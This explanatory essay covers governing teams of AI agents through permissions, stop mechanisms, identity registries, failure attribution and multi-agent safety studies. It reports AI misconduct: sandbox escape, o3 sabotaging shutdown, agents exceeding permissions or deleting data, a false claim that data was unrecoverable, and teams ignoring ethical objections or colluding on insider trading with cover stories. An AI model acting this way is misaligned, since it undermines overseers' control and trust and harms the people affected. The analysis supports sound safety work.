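The reviewer can spend the other 40 readings on a random sample of messages and refunds. The owner needs some way to estimate *p*, so the sample is useful even though it looks wasteful by the formula. If 40 readings turn up no errors, the owner can conclude only that the error rate is probably below 7.5%. After 75 days the reviewer will have read 3,000, and if none of them contains an error, the rate is probably below 0.1%, provided nobody has changed the agents in the meantime.

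The formula is easy to misapply to decisions that repeat. One wrong answer to a customer costs $5, but a mistake in the standard wording about guarantees could make all 37,000 of a day's answers wrong, costing $185,000. At the same 2% error rate, reviewing a change to that wording is worth almost $3,000. People should therefore approve changes to prompts, permissions and standard texts, and leave individual answers to the agents.

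The reviewer's chance of catching the error, *c*, matters as much as the size of the loss. A person who sees only the certificate that X, Y and Z saw will probably approve the heater too, so *c* is close to zero and the review is worth almost nothing, even with $2 million at stake. To catch the error, the reviewer needs to read the complaints file or call the technician. Hurrying also lowers *c*. A reviewer who makes 2,000 decisions in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each.

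It also matters who bears the loss *L*. If the heater company owns only $100,000 and the law cannot reach its owner, a fire can cost them at most $100,000, and reviewing a relisting is worth $5 to them instead of $100. The review costs $15, so they would save money by skipping it, even though the customer could still lose the house. This is Fama and Jensen's problem again, except that now the owner is the one who does not bear the whole loss. Liability or compulsory insurance might solve it, but better permissions won't.

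Aghion and Tirole similarly conclude that a principal should keep the decisions that matter a great deal to it and those on which the agent's preferences are a poor guide. They observe that head offices traditionally keep control of long-term investment, advertising and bargaining with unions, and leave manufacturing and purchasing to the divisions. This custom is not a safe guide for AI agents, because purchasing was what Mona did worst at the Stockholm café.

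Deadlines can undo a division of authority between people and agents. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the sooner a product will go out of date, the less time the principal spends investigating before approving it. An agent whose proposals arrive late may therefore get less scrutiny. For decisions reserved for people, a company can prevent this by treating silence as a refusal.

### Writing the rights into the system

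The written record of permissions that Duet recommends is the World Economic Forum's Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. The profile also covers the contexts and conditions in which an agent may act, and who oversees it. Each profile applies to one use of an agent, so the same agent can have wide powers over customer messages and narrow ones over refunds. These powers can grow as the agent proves reliable, or shrink if it misbehaves. When several agents work together, the profile covers them as one system. This would suit the heater company, because anyone authorising X, Y and Z together would have to examine the voting rule as well as the three voters.

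A written profile can't enforce its own limits, so the company also has to build them into the software. An agent gets into other systems with a credential, a kind of digital key. A scoped credential allows only certain actions, perhaps for a few hours. The refund agent's credential might let it read orders and return money to the card that paid, but not change a customer's bank details. The payment system itself should check the credential, because agents can misread their instructions. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission they did not have.

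A spending limit should apply to an agent's total spending for a day or with a supplier. If the limit is only $500 per payment, an agent can make a $4,900 purchase in ten payments of $490, perhaps without intending to evade the rule.

Limits on an agent's authority can also fail when agents delegate. A sensible rule is that an agent can pass on only permissions it has, so that no sub-agent has more authority than the agent that started it. But if a lead agent with a $500 limit starts 20 sub-agents and gives each the same limit, together they can spend $10,000, so they need to draw on one shared budget. An agent can also get around its own limits by asking an agent with more permissions to act for it, which programmers call the confused deputy problem. An agent that issues refunds should therefore check whether the requester has the right to a refund, as well as whether it can pay one.

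An approval threshold can be calculated from the point at which a review breaks even, *L* = *k*/(*pc*), which is about $94 for the refunds in the table. The agent could pay smaller refunds alone and send larger ones to a person. A threshold can also depend on the kind of action. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI generally requires employees who use Codex, its programming agent, to turn on Auto-Review. This feature judges whether an action looks risky and, if so, refers it back to the employee.

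These settings divide authority inside the company, but they do not necessarily bind outsiders. Agency law can sometimes hold a company to a deal that its agent had no permission to make. A right to approve a decision also does not automatically come with a duty to explain it afterwards.

### The right to stop

A busy company has to let agents make most decisions without prior approval and intervene later, an arrangement Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation. The principal can stop the work, but stopping it causes some loss, so the principal will step in only when continuing would cause a larger one. This works well for a bad advertising campaign, which loses money gradually, but a relisted heater can cause its whole loss in one night.

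People's authority over an agent also depends on being able to stop it in time. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes a training run in September 2026 in which an agent reached the internet from a closed test environment. The monitoring system raised an alert within minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it soon after. OpenAI had the right to stop the agent throughout, but the run did not stop automatically as the company had expected, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours later.

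OpenAI has since built a central system for stopping research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, not counting the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do. At 40,000 decisions a day, the heater company would make about 16 decisions in 35 seconds and about 4,200 in two and a half hours.

Where the stop takes effect matters too. 日本時事新聞 reports that Control Room acts on the shared machinery that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher hasn't written a stop function into a particular program. The machinery stores its permission checks for a short time, which causes the delay that OpenAI is trying to reduce to zero. If Control Room breaks down, the models' output stops. A shop with the same design would lose sales whenever the stop system failed, which is probably acceptable for relisting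 heaters but excessive for answering customers.

Control Room is part of a wider scheme that OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out on 18 November 2026. A model passes from research to use by staff and then to public release, with a safety review before each move. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it thinks nobody can yet depend on training alone to prevent harm. As in Duet's profile, a model gets more freedom only after its developer has more evidence about it.

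Microsoft is working on the model's own behaviour. Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* runs to 37 pages and is meant to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for the company's future models (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*). Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around a rule. A model that behaved this way would be useful in situations that nobody had anticipated when setting its permissions. However, it is much harder to establish that a model will accept shutdown in circumstances nobody has tried than to test a spending limit, which an owner can do in an afternoon.

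Lawmakers disagree about who should have the authority to stop an AI system. Stan reports that one bill in the US Congress would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down a dangerous system, while another would leave that decision to the companies. Either power might be hard to use on a large model, which can run in many data centres that its developer does not fully control.

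A company should probably give more parties the right to stop a sale than the right to approve one, because a wrong approval can do more harm. If a checking agent wrongly blocks a heater, the company loses a few days' sales of one product, but if it wrongly approves the heater, a house may burn down. The owner could therefore let any one of the forty agents halt a relisting, but let customers only report problems, since they might halt sales as a joke. Restarting the sale is also an approval, and a person who has seen the complaints should make that decision.

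## Finding out which agent did it

After the fire, the owner of the heater company would want to know which of the forty agents to repair, and the customer's lawyer would want to know who to sue. In a human firm, both could start by asking who was on duty. An employee has one body and one name, and is still the same person when the investigator arrives six months later, but none of this is necessarily true of an AI agent.

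*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses a story set in 2030 to show how hard it can be to identify the agent responsible. A householder lets Claude speed up a slow internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, some of which consult a service built on another company's model, while a group of small open-source agents examines nearby routers. Three months later the FBI calls, because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. One of the proposed connections was authorised by a version of Claude that nobody recognises, and the small agents no longer exist.

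The seventeen copies that took part had the same weights but different tasks and memories, so they could count as one agent or as many. If copies pool their notes, it becomes unclear which memories belong to which copy. An agent can also change piece by piece, as Claudius did with each new model, and separate agents can share a model. Investigators cannot read an agent's goals from its weights, so they have to infer them from behaviour, and two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals.

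### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues divide the problem in two. *Thin identity* ties each act of an AI to a responsible human, much as a bank's identity checks tie each payment to a customer. A lawyer for a harmed customer can then start with that human, even if nobody ever works out which agent went wrong. Some owners will try to prevent this, because hard-to-trace agents can help them avoid liability and starting a new instance is much easier than stealing a human identity.

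*Thick identity* means picking out the AI itself, as a unit that persists, has fairly stable goals, and would change its behaviour if the law threatened those goals. Arbel and colleagues think the law needs this as well. They compare a legal system that can hold only human owners liable to one that can hold only Walmart liable when a Walmart employee murders people. The managers may have had no way to foresee the killings, but the employee could have chosen not to commit them. Similarly, an owner who watched every agent closely enough to prevent all harm would lose most of the benefit of using them.

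A penalty also has to fall on the right agent or group of agents. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and a law that always blames Anna. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. But if each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes, and the law has to punish both. Copies of an AI agent could be in either position.

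There is a little evidence on whether an AI model's self-interest extends to its copies. In tests by Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. Among the models that resisted shutdown, resistance increased when the prompt warned that the computer held the only copy. Arbel and colleagues, who cite these tests, take this increase as a sign that some models extend their self-interest to their copies, but the sign is weak because a dramatic sentence in a prompt can change a model's behaviour for other reasons.

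### The A-corp

Their solution avoids counting the agents at all. An "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, would be a company that humans own and any collection of AIs runs. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and its owners' names would be on record. (Whether AI-run companies should be legal persons is a larger question.)

The owner would give a managing AI a private cryptographic key, a secret code that produces signatures nobody else can forge. Anything signed with the key would be an act of the company, and anything unsigned would have no legal effect. The manager could give other agents narrower keys as scoped credentials. If the heater company were an A-corp, an investigator could trace the signature on the relisting back through each delegation to the master key and the owner. The company could not plead that an agent had exceeded its authority, because the law would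 not recognise any agent apart from the company.

Registration would thus provide thin identity. Owners would normally risk only what they had put into the company, though a court could hold them personally liable if they had left it without adequate funds or ordered the wrongdoing themselves.

Thick identity is supposed to emerge without anyone designing it. Agents need money and computing power whatever their goals, and the A-corp would hold both. Agents with the master key would therefore share control only with agents whose goals matched their own. An A-corp that shared control carelessly would waste its money and close. Each surviving A-corp would behave like a single agent with coherent goals, and would take care not to harm people because paying damages would reduce its resources.

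But this threat works only through the A-corp's property, which the owner can take away. In a footnote, Arbel and colleagues concede that an owner might withdraw all the assets as dividends and wind the company up. They reply that a sensible owner might instead pay the AIs a kind of salary by letting them spend some of the assets on their own goals. That might work for a very capable manager, but it is hard to see what the heater company's owner would gain by paying Y.

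The threat is even weaker when the harm is large. If the heater company has $100,000, a court can take at most 5% of what the fire cost, and an agent whose task ends today may have no use for the money tomorrow. Arbel and colleagues promise to address criminals who switch identities and "catastrophic one-shot harms", but their chapter of replies doesn't discuss switching identities. On sudden large harms, they argue mainly that the law could confiscate the assets of a dangerous A-corp, which other A-corps would also have reason to resist. Neither would help the people already harmed. Weeding out careless A-corps has a similar flaw, because customers would bear losses before those A-corps closed.

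The A-corp is therefore a good proposal for thin identity, which it would provide with technology that banks and websites already use. The claim about thick identity is a prediction about a market that does not exist. Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal penalties, but this does not show that a company of agents would organise itself around such penalties.

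### How much each vote mattered

Suppose the heater company's records are complete, and the owner knows exactly how each agent voted. The owner might still ask how much each vote contributed. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, define an agent's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

1/(*k* + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this agent. An agent that was not a cause at all scores 0. In an election won by six votes to five, each winning voter scores 1, because any of them could have reversed the result alone. If the vote was eleven to nil, five others would have to switch before one person's vote mattered, so each voter scores 1/6.

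In the heater company, each question passed by two votes to one, so changing any single yes to a no would have kept the heater off sale. *k* is therefore 0 and the score is 1 for all three agents, even though Y and Z would each have refused the relisting if their own answers had decided it. If all three had answered yes to both questions, one other vote would have had to change before any agent's vote could change the outcome, and each agent would have scored 1/2.

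The measure tracks how close an agent came to deciding the outcome, regardless of how well it judged the heater. This is why three agents that all missed the danger score lower than Y and Z, which each raised an objection. Chockler and Halpern admit that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. People seem to reason in a similar way about groups. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey, describes an experiment with a triangle-counting game in which the measure predicted participants' judgements of responsibility better than a simple test of whether one person's action changed the result.

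An owner could lower every agent's score by adding more checkers. If forty agents voted unanimously, nineteen others would have to switch before any one agent's vote could change the result, so each would score 1/20. Engineers often want low scores, which mean the system can survive the failure of one part. But forty agents that share a model may fail together, however low their scores.

Nobody can use the scores directly to divide up the $2 million in damage either, because they add up to 3 for the actual vote and 1.5 for the unanimous one, rather than 1.

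The scores also depend on what the investigator includes, though they are easy to calculate once that is decided. If the investigator considers only the votes, three agents are responsible. But the heater would also have stayed off sale if the company had asked each agent for an overall verdict, so whoever chose the voting rule also scores 1. The agent that kept the overheating reports to itself scores 1 too, if the reports would have changed X's or Z's answer about complaints.

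None of this takes account of what the agents knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a *degree of blame*, which is the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected to bear, given its beliefs before it acted:

blame = the sum, over every situation the agent thought possible, of (probability of the situation × degree of responsibility in it)

Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has responsibility 1 for the death, and the others have responsibility 0. But if each thinks his own rifle is as likely as any other to have the live bullets, each marksman has blame 1/10.

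If Y put the chance of a fire at 1% and expected its vote to be decisive, its blame for the fire would be 0.01. If it had known about the overheating reports and put the chance at 30%, its blame would be 0.3. The same calculation can use what an agent *should* have known. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame is zero based on what the doctor knew, but a lawyer would argue that the doctor should have known the risk and checked. That argument is harder to make against Y if nobody had given it access to the reports, and the question is then what the owner should have known.

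The owner can look up the text Y had when it voted. But Y's probabilities are not recorded, and a company's intent is even harder to prove. Chockler and Halpern also leave out intentions and the alternatives open to the agent, so neither number measures moral responsibility.

### Tracing failures from logs

In practice the owner would start with a long log and not know where the mistake was. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could find the mistake. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains logs of 184 failed attempts by 127 multi-agent systems to answer practical questions, often by searching the web. An algorithm assembled most of these systems, and their logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system of five agents, and have up to 130 steps.

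Three human experts marked the "decisive error" in each log, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The work took them 84 hours in total, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers.

Zhang and colleagues then had language models search the logs in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time until the model reported a mistake, or repeatedly splitting the log and choosing the half it judged to contain the mistake. The best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for naming the exact step was right 14.2%. Reading the whole log worked better for finding the agent, while reading step by step usually worked better for finding the step. On the longest logs, accuracy at naming the step fell almost to zero.

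Newer methods do much better. The method in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) first works out which step used information from which earlier step. It then traces the final error backwards, looks separately for agents stuck in a loop, and picks up to four suspect steps. Finally, a model judges whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure. This method scores higher on the Magentic-One logs, while the one in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) scores higher on the shorter logs. For the scores in the table, no model was given the right answer to the original question.

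| What the model had to name | Chance | GPT-4o in 2025 | Better of the two 2026 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, in algorithm-built teams | 29% | 51% | 71% |
| Step, in algorithm-built teams | 19% | 17% | 55% |
| Agent, in Magentic-One | 12% | 53% | 74% |
| Step, in Magentic-One | 4% | 9% | 33% |

Better models explain part of the gain. Reading step by step, GPT-4o found 15% of the decisive steps in the shorter logs, and Claude Opus 5 now finds 42%. But Liao and colleagues reached 50% with GPT-4o, so the method matters too. The newest methods differ little. Liao and colleagues' method found the decisive step in two more of the 58 Magentic-One logs than the next best method did.

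Even so, the best of these methods picks the wrong step in two out of three Magentic-One logs. Much of the difficulty comes from having several agents. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026), which uses a larger successor called Who&When Pro, leaves out single-agent logs because models already trace those almost perfectly.

Some failures may have no single right answer. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) notes that many of these datasets assume one clear root cause, and warns that a method can raise its score just by exploiting where the marked step usually appears in the log. *DeFA* (2026) reports that some logs in Who&When Pro have several acceptable answers. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore introduces a benchmark that keeps the judgements of several experts. The heater fire is one such case. Correcting any one of X, Y or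 Z would have prevented it, so the rule in Who&When would pick whichever of them happened to vote first.

Tracing is more reliable across many failures than for a single one. In the Magentic-One logs as a whole, every method that Zhang and colleagues tried correctly identified the web browser as the agent responsible for the most failures. That result can help an owner decide which agent to improve, but it would not establish for a court what caused a particular incident.

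### What the logs leave out

Li, writing as an actuary in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, describes how hard real incidents are to reconstruct. In one, the open-source agent OpenClaw deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Li says it was not straightforward to establish what the agent had done and why, because the audit trail was thin and the agent does not always behave the same way.

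A log may also omit the information the agent was responding to. The experts who marked the Who&When logs had to visit the websites a browsing agent had used to see whether the information was missing or the agent had failed to find it. An investigator who checks months later may find that the page has changed.

A log of messages also has no entry for a message that nobody sent. The heater company's log would show the votes, but not that one agent had not passed on the overheating reports. To find that out, the investigator would need a record of what information each agent held.

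Many models write out their reasoning before they act. They produce this text in the same way as any other text, and the reason they give may not be what drove the decision. Suppose Y writes that it accepted the certificate because a technician had signed it. If Y accepts the certificate just as often when the owner reruns the decision without the signature, the signature cannot have mattered much. What an agent reports afterwards can also be wrong. Arbel and colleagues mention that the Replit assistant that deleted a live database also told its user, falsely, that the data could not be recovered.

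Rerunning a decision is therefore better evidence than reading about it. Liao and colleagues ask a model to judge what would have happened, rather than rerunning the decision. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that somebody has to run the altered history. To do this, a company must save the model version, the settings, all the text the agent had and every reply from its tools. That might be too much to store for 40,000 decisions a day, but it is easy for ten relistings. The model's provider must also still offer the same model.

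### Identifiers and registries

A simpler improvement is to attach an identifier to each act. Arbel and colleagues propose a national registry that lists every A-corp, its owners and its public keys. An agent would sign each order with the matching private key, and the supplier's computer would check the signature against the registry in well under a second. Browsers already make a similar check when they connect securely to a website. The registry could also list each agent's limits, so that if an agent's limit were $10,000, a larger order would fail, like a card payment over the cardholder's limit. Suppliers would not normally learn the owner's name, but investigators could obtain it.

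Kurz (2026), in *Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating*, also proposes identifiers for machines, with a person or company answering for what each machine does, though the proposal is so far only a design. Companies can already have a Legal Entity Identifier, a code that identifies them worldwide, and a newer version lets officers prove their role. Kurz would add a rule that nobody can trust a company's identity more than the identities of the people behind it. The amount of checking would depend on the act, so an agent that answers questions would need to prove less than one that borrows money.

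A signature proves which key was used, but not which program used it. If X gives its key to a sub-agent, the log will show X for the actions of both. The customer whose house burned down can still trace the key to the owner, who is the same in either case. But the owner has to decide what to repair, and would do better to give every instance its own key that expires when the task ends.

Arbel and colleagues doubt that voluntary registration would be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never had a chance to check its credentials, and a money launderer wouldn't want to. They want the law to require agents to present credentials and businesses to verify them, perhaps by making businesses share the liability if they fail to check. A milder version would cover only high-risk fields such as finance and healthcare.

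A registry would add little in the heater case, since the company's name is presumably on the receipt. It would help more with the hijacked network, where several companies had agents involved and each could deny that the unknown Claude was its own.

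## Whether safe agents make a safe organisation

Even if each of the heater company's checking agents passed every test, the company could still put a dangerous heater on sale because of the rule it uses to combine their votes. Testing agents one at a time is enough only if safety composes, meaning that safe parts always make a safe whole.

In principle, an organisation can be either less safe or safer than its individual agents. If a job passes through forty agents, and each independently makes a mistake one time in 1,000, about 4% of jobs will contain a mistake (1 − 0.999⁴⁰). But if any of three checkers can block the sale of a dangerous heater, and each independently misses 10% of dangerous heaters, all three will miss only 0.1%. Real agents' mistakes are not independent, so researchers have to build teams of agents and test them.

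In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same 12 business tasks to single agents and to teams of agents running on the same model. Ten were consulting jobs modelled on cases in which a US federal agency had accused a company of breaking the law, such as a bank that increased its profits through discriminatory lending. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams wrote more effective proposals than the single agents, but scored 2.92 points lower for ethics on a scale from 1 to 7. Single agents refused more often, which explains part of the gap, but 2.27 points remained after the researchers removed the refusals. Some team members objected on ethical grounds, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them.

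### The sepsis test

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause. In one of its tasks, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating only the 27 needed to reach 95% while discharging everyone else would cost $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide how many cases to miss in order to save money.

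In the basic team, a project manager split the work into eight parts and eight coders wrote one part each. The researchers ran the team about 30 times on each of five Claude models. On Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the team's programs caught about 17 fewer of the 28 sepsis patients than a single agent's did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gaps for the other models ranged from 1 to 36 points.

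The second task was a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. An owner therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from how its model behaves when it works alone, or even from how the same team behaved on a different task.

### Diffusion of responsibility

Srinivasan and colleagues' main explanation is diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Psychologists have studied it in bystanders to emergencies since the 1960s. Each coder in the sepsis team had one part of the program to write. Some never ran the whole program on patient data, so they didn't see how many cases it missed. Others saw the missed cases and did nothing, argued that they were acceptable, or named another agent that should fix them.

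To measure this, the researchers had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent in a run tested the complete program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but adjusting for those three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points.

This is good evidence but not proof. The researchers could randomly assign team structures but not behaviours, so something else may have affected both the behaviours and the scores. The explanation also works much less well for the news recommender, where the same adjustment removed only 2 of 12 points.

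Staying within one's own task is often what an owner wants. A coder that rewrote the others' work whenever it disagreed with them would be a hazard too. But if every agent keeps to its own part, nobody may be looking at the whole product. (Whether anyone deserves blame in such a case is a separate question.)

### An agent with the job of safety

Most of the obvious remedies did not close the gap consistently. The researchers had no consistent success with a group chat, or with reviews by a paired reviewer, the other coders or the manager. Instructions were also unreliable, whether they told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system, told every coder to take personal responsibility for safety, or told coders to report any concerns to the manager.

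Teams did best when the manager both wrote a safety specification before dividing up the work and named one coder as safety lead, responsible for making the finished program safe and allowed to change any file. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the share of sepsis cases each team caught and the share caught by a single agent on the same model.

| Model | Basic team | With group chat | With safety lead | With lead and specification |
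|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 | −5 | +19 | +25 |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 | −20 | −13 | −7 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 | −38 | +3 | +1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −1 | +15 | +18 |
| Opus 4.1 | −5 | +2 | −5 | +6 |

With both changes, the team caught more cases than a single agent on four of the five models, so a team can be safer than one agent. The comparison somewhat favours the teams, because their prompts now stressed safety and the single agent's did not. When the researchers included a single agent whose prompt also stressed safety, the teams were near the top of the range for single agents, not above it. A program can also catch every case by treating everybody, which costs $4,000 a patient.

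The two changes seem to work differently. The lead made testing and fixing more common. The specification barely affected either, but probably made each coder more cautious about its own part. In the consulting tasks, an ethics lead outside the chain of command also helped teams running on Opus 4.1.

The safety lead ran on the same model as the coders it corrected, so the improvement came from its role and not from better judgement. But authority alone may not be enough, since Seymour Cash, the chief executive agent in Project Vend, had plenty of it and still approved most requests for lenient treatment. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), appointing a chief executive made little difference to how well swarms of agents built a computer game.

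If the owner of the heater company lets all forty agents halt a relisting, the right may go unused, because no agent has the job of looking for a reason to halt one. The owner should also give one agent the task of deciding whether a repaired heater is safe to sell, and let it read both the repair records and the complaints.

### One agent for everyone, or one each

The sepsis team worked for a single client. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that act for different people who have to share something. They compared a coordinator, one agent serving everyone, with a team in which each person had an agent and the agents could send one another messages. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of their four settings:

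| Setting | What people shared | Measure | Coordinator | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research lab | An overnight budget for using AI models | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Software project | Testing time before a release | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic | A full appointment calendar | Urgent patients booked in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

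In the fourth setting, groups ordered food or booked a trip, and one person had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

The teams failed for different reasons. In the lab, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four agents to sixteen. Agents on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models instead cancelled or cut back one another's jobs without consent, between four and seven times per run. In the group orders, someone had almost always told the ordering agent about the special request, but in a third to a half of the runs the agent hadn't read the message when it placed the order.

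The remedies that worked also differed between settings. In the lab, a lead agent told to rank jobs by value helped teams of four and eight beat the coordinator, but not teams of sixteen. In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised the Opus 5 team from 71% to 95%, above the 84% of a coordinator without those instructions. For the group orders, giving a lead sole control of the checkout did no better than rerunning the failed orders. Software that blocked the checkout until the agent had read its messages rescued 73% of Opus 5's failed orders, compared with 46% for a rerun.

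That last remedy is a clear success for governing an organisation as software. The owner of the heater company could use the same design to block any relisting while the sales agent has unread messages about the product. Unlike these groups, the company has a single owner, but its departments could still compete for a shared budget. It also couldn't replace forty agents with one coordinator if the work were too much for a single agent to follow.

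### What agents tell one another

In the heater company, the agent that had the overheating reports never passed them on, so the other agents did not even have an unread message. Anthropic tested a similar problem by dividing facts among four agents. The facts they all had pointed to the wrong choice, and only facts held by individual agents pointed to the right one. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with between 17% and 36% for groups on other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) reports that discussion stops improving a group's answers once its members withhold enough of their disagreement.

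Rules can be lost in the same way. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) reports that agents broke company policies mostly when data moved between departments and the agent using it did not know the source department's policy. Claude Opus 4.6 broke the rules in 13.8% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 97.5%, so the choice of model also matters a great deal.

However, more communication is not always safer. In *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026), teams of four agents that could communicate completed 96.5% of their legitimate tasks and broke rules in 21.4% of cases, while isolated agents completed 56.0% and broke rules in 1.0% of cases. This comparison does not establish that communication caused the difference, but another test in the same study gives stronger evidence. Hiding a message from the agent that was about to act reduced violations by 18.6 percentage points. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their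 Peers?* (2026) found that one agent's admission of cheating can make others cheat more and that one honest agent can make them cheat less, though neither affected agents that had already decided what to do.

*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the worst result, from a simulated trading firm. Single agents traded on inside information in 35.4% of runs, and teams of three did so in 68.2%, often agreeing on a cover story afterwards. The agents ran on older open-weight models, so the exact rates are probably a poor guide to current ones.

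Teams don't always do worse than single agents. When Shen and colleagues repeated their tests with Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap almost disappeared in the consulting and sepsis tasks but stayed the same size in the news task. They found no consistent gap for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which scored poorly for ethics with or without a team. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) argues that separate duties, hostile review and restricted access to information can make reliable groups out of unreliable agents, as they do in human institutions. The sepsis results support this for a well-placed safety lead but not for review. *Architecture matters for multi agent security* varied the roles, connections and memory of agent teams, and reports that the safest arrangement in one setting was the riskiest in another. A company therefore probably can't assume that a structure that is safe in a different business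 will be safe in its own.

### Matching failures to controls

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, classifies the ways agents fail together. It lists five failures of interaction for a company that controls all its own agents. The examples from the heater company are invented.

| Failure | In the heater company | A control |
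|---|---|---|
| **Communication failure:** agents misunderstand or omit something | A repair agent does not mention that it changed a part | A handoff form with required fields, which stops the work if one is blank |
| **Cascading error:** one agent accepts another's mistake as fact | A wrong model number in the repair record ends up on the certificate | Check the final result against the original task |
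| **False consensus:** agents agree on a wrong answer | X, Y and Z share a model and overlook the same defect | Hide the other votes until each agent has answered, and use different models |
| **Drift:** shared records or terms move away from the facts | "Certified" comes to mean that a certificate exists, whatever it says | Regularly compare shared records with an outside source |
| **Leakage:** information reaches someone who should not have it | One customer's address appears in a reply to another | Give each agent only the data it may pass on |

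Failures of supervision are a separate problem. For example, if a lead agent stops but its sub-agents keep running, nobody controls the sub-agents. A stop order should therefore pass down to every sub-agent, and each sub-agent should shut down after a fixed time even if it receives no order.

Reid and colleagues leave each company to decide which controls are worth using. Some, such as using a variety of models, are weaker than they look. In AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share computers and a group chat, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent looked for the list, did not find it, and created an empty file with its name. Four agents then spent four days searching for the contents, although people kept telling them that the list did not exist. The agents ran on different models, but this did not prevent the mistake. A label on the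 file showing who had created it, and from what, might have helped more.

Using only one model is still risky, because its copies tend to act alike. When Anthropic started 30 agents on the same project at once, 18 gave their code branches the same name. In another test, agents sent 2.4 million requests to a shared queue, which accepted 117. Small differences between agents can help. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports that giving each agent a different number, rather than the same one, helped some groups finish their jobs.

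### Testing the whole company

Programmers call a test of assembled parts an integration test. To run one, the heater company's owner would give an isolated copy of all forty agents some heaters with known defects. One heater might have a valid certificate but a changed part, and another a complaint that only one agent had seen. The owner would then count how many of these heaters the agents put back on sale. Reid and colleagues suggest starting with a few agents and a few permitted actions, then adding more, and deliberately causing faults such as a late message or a missing sub-agent.

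This test would probably have exposed the voting rule, but it takes much more computation than testing agents separately because each trial involves the whole company. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of defective heaters would get through, the owner would need 300 independent trials in which none did. Paliskara and colleagues used about 3.4 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models process, to run 74 of their scenarios once each with teams on Opus 5. The owner should repeat the test after changing a model, a prompt or a role.

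Roles belong on that list because moving responsibility for safety to one agent changed the sepsis results more than most of the technical fixes did. An agent's role description is also a file, so the software view can accommodate much of this evidence, provided that the owner tests the organisation's structure as well as the individual agents.

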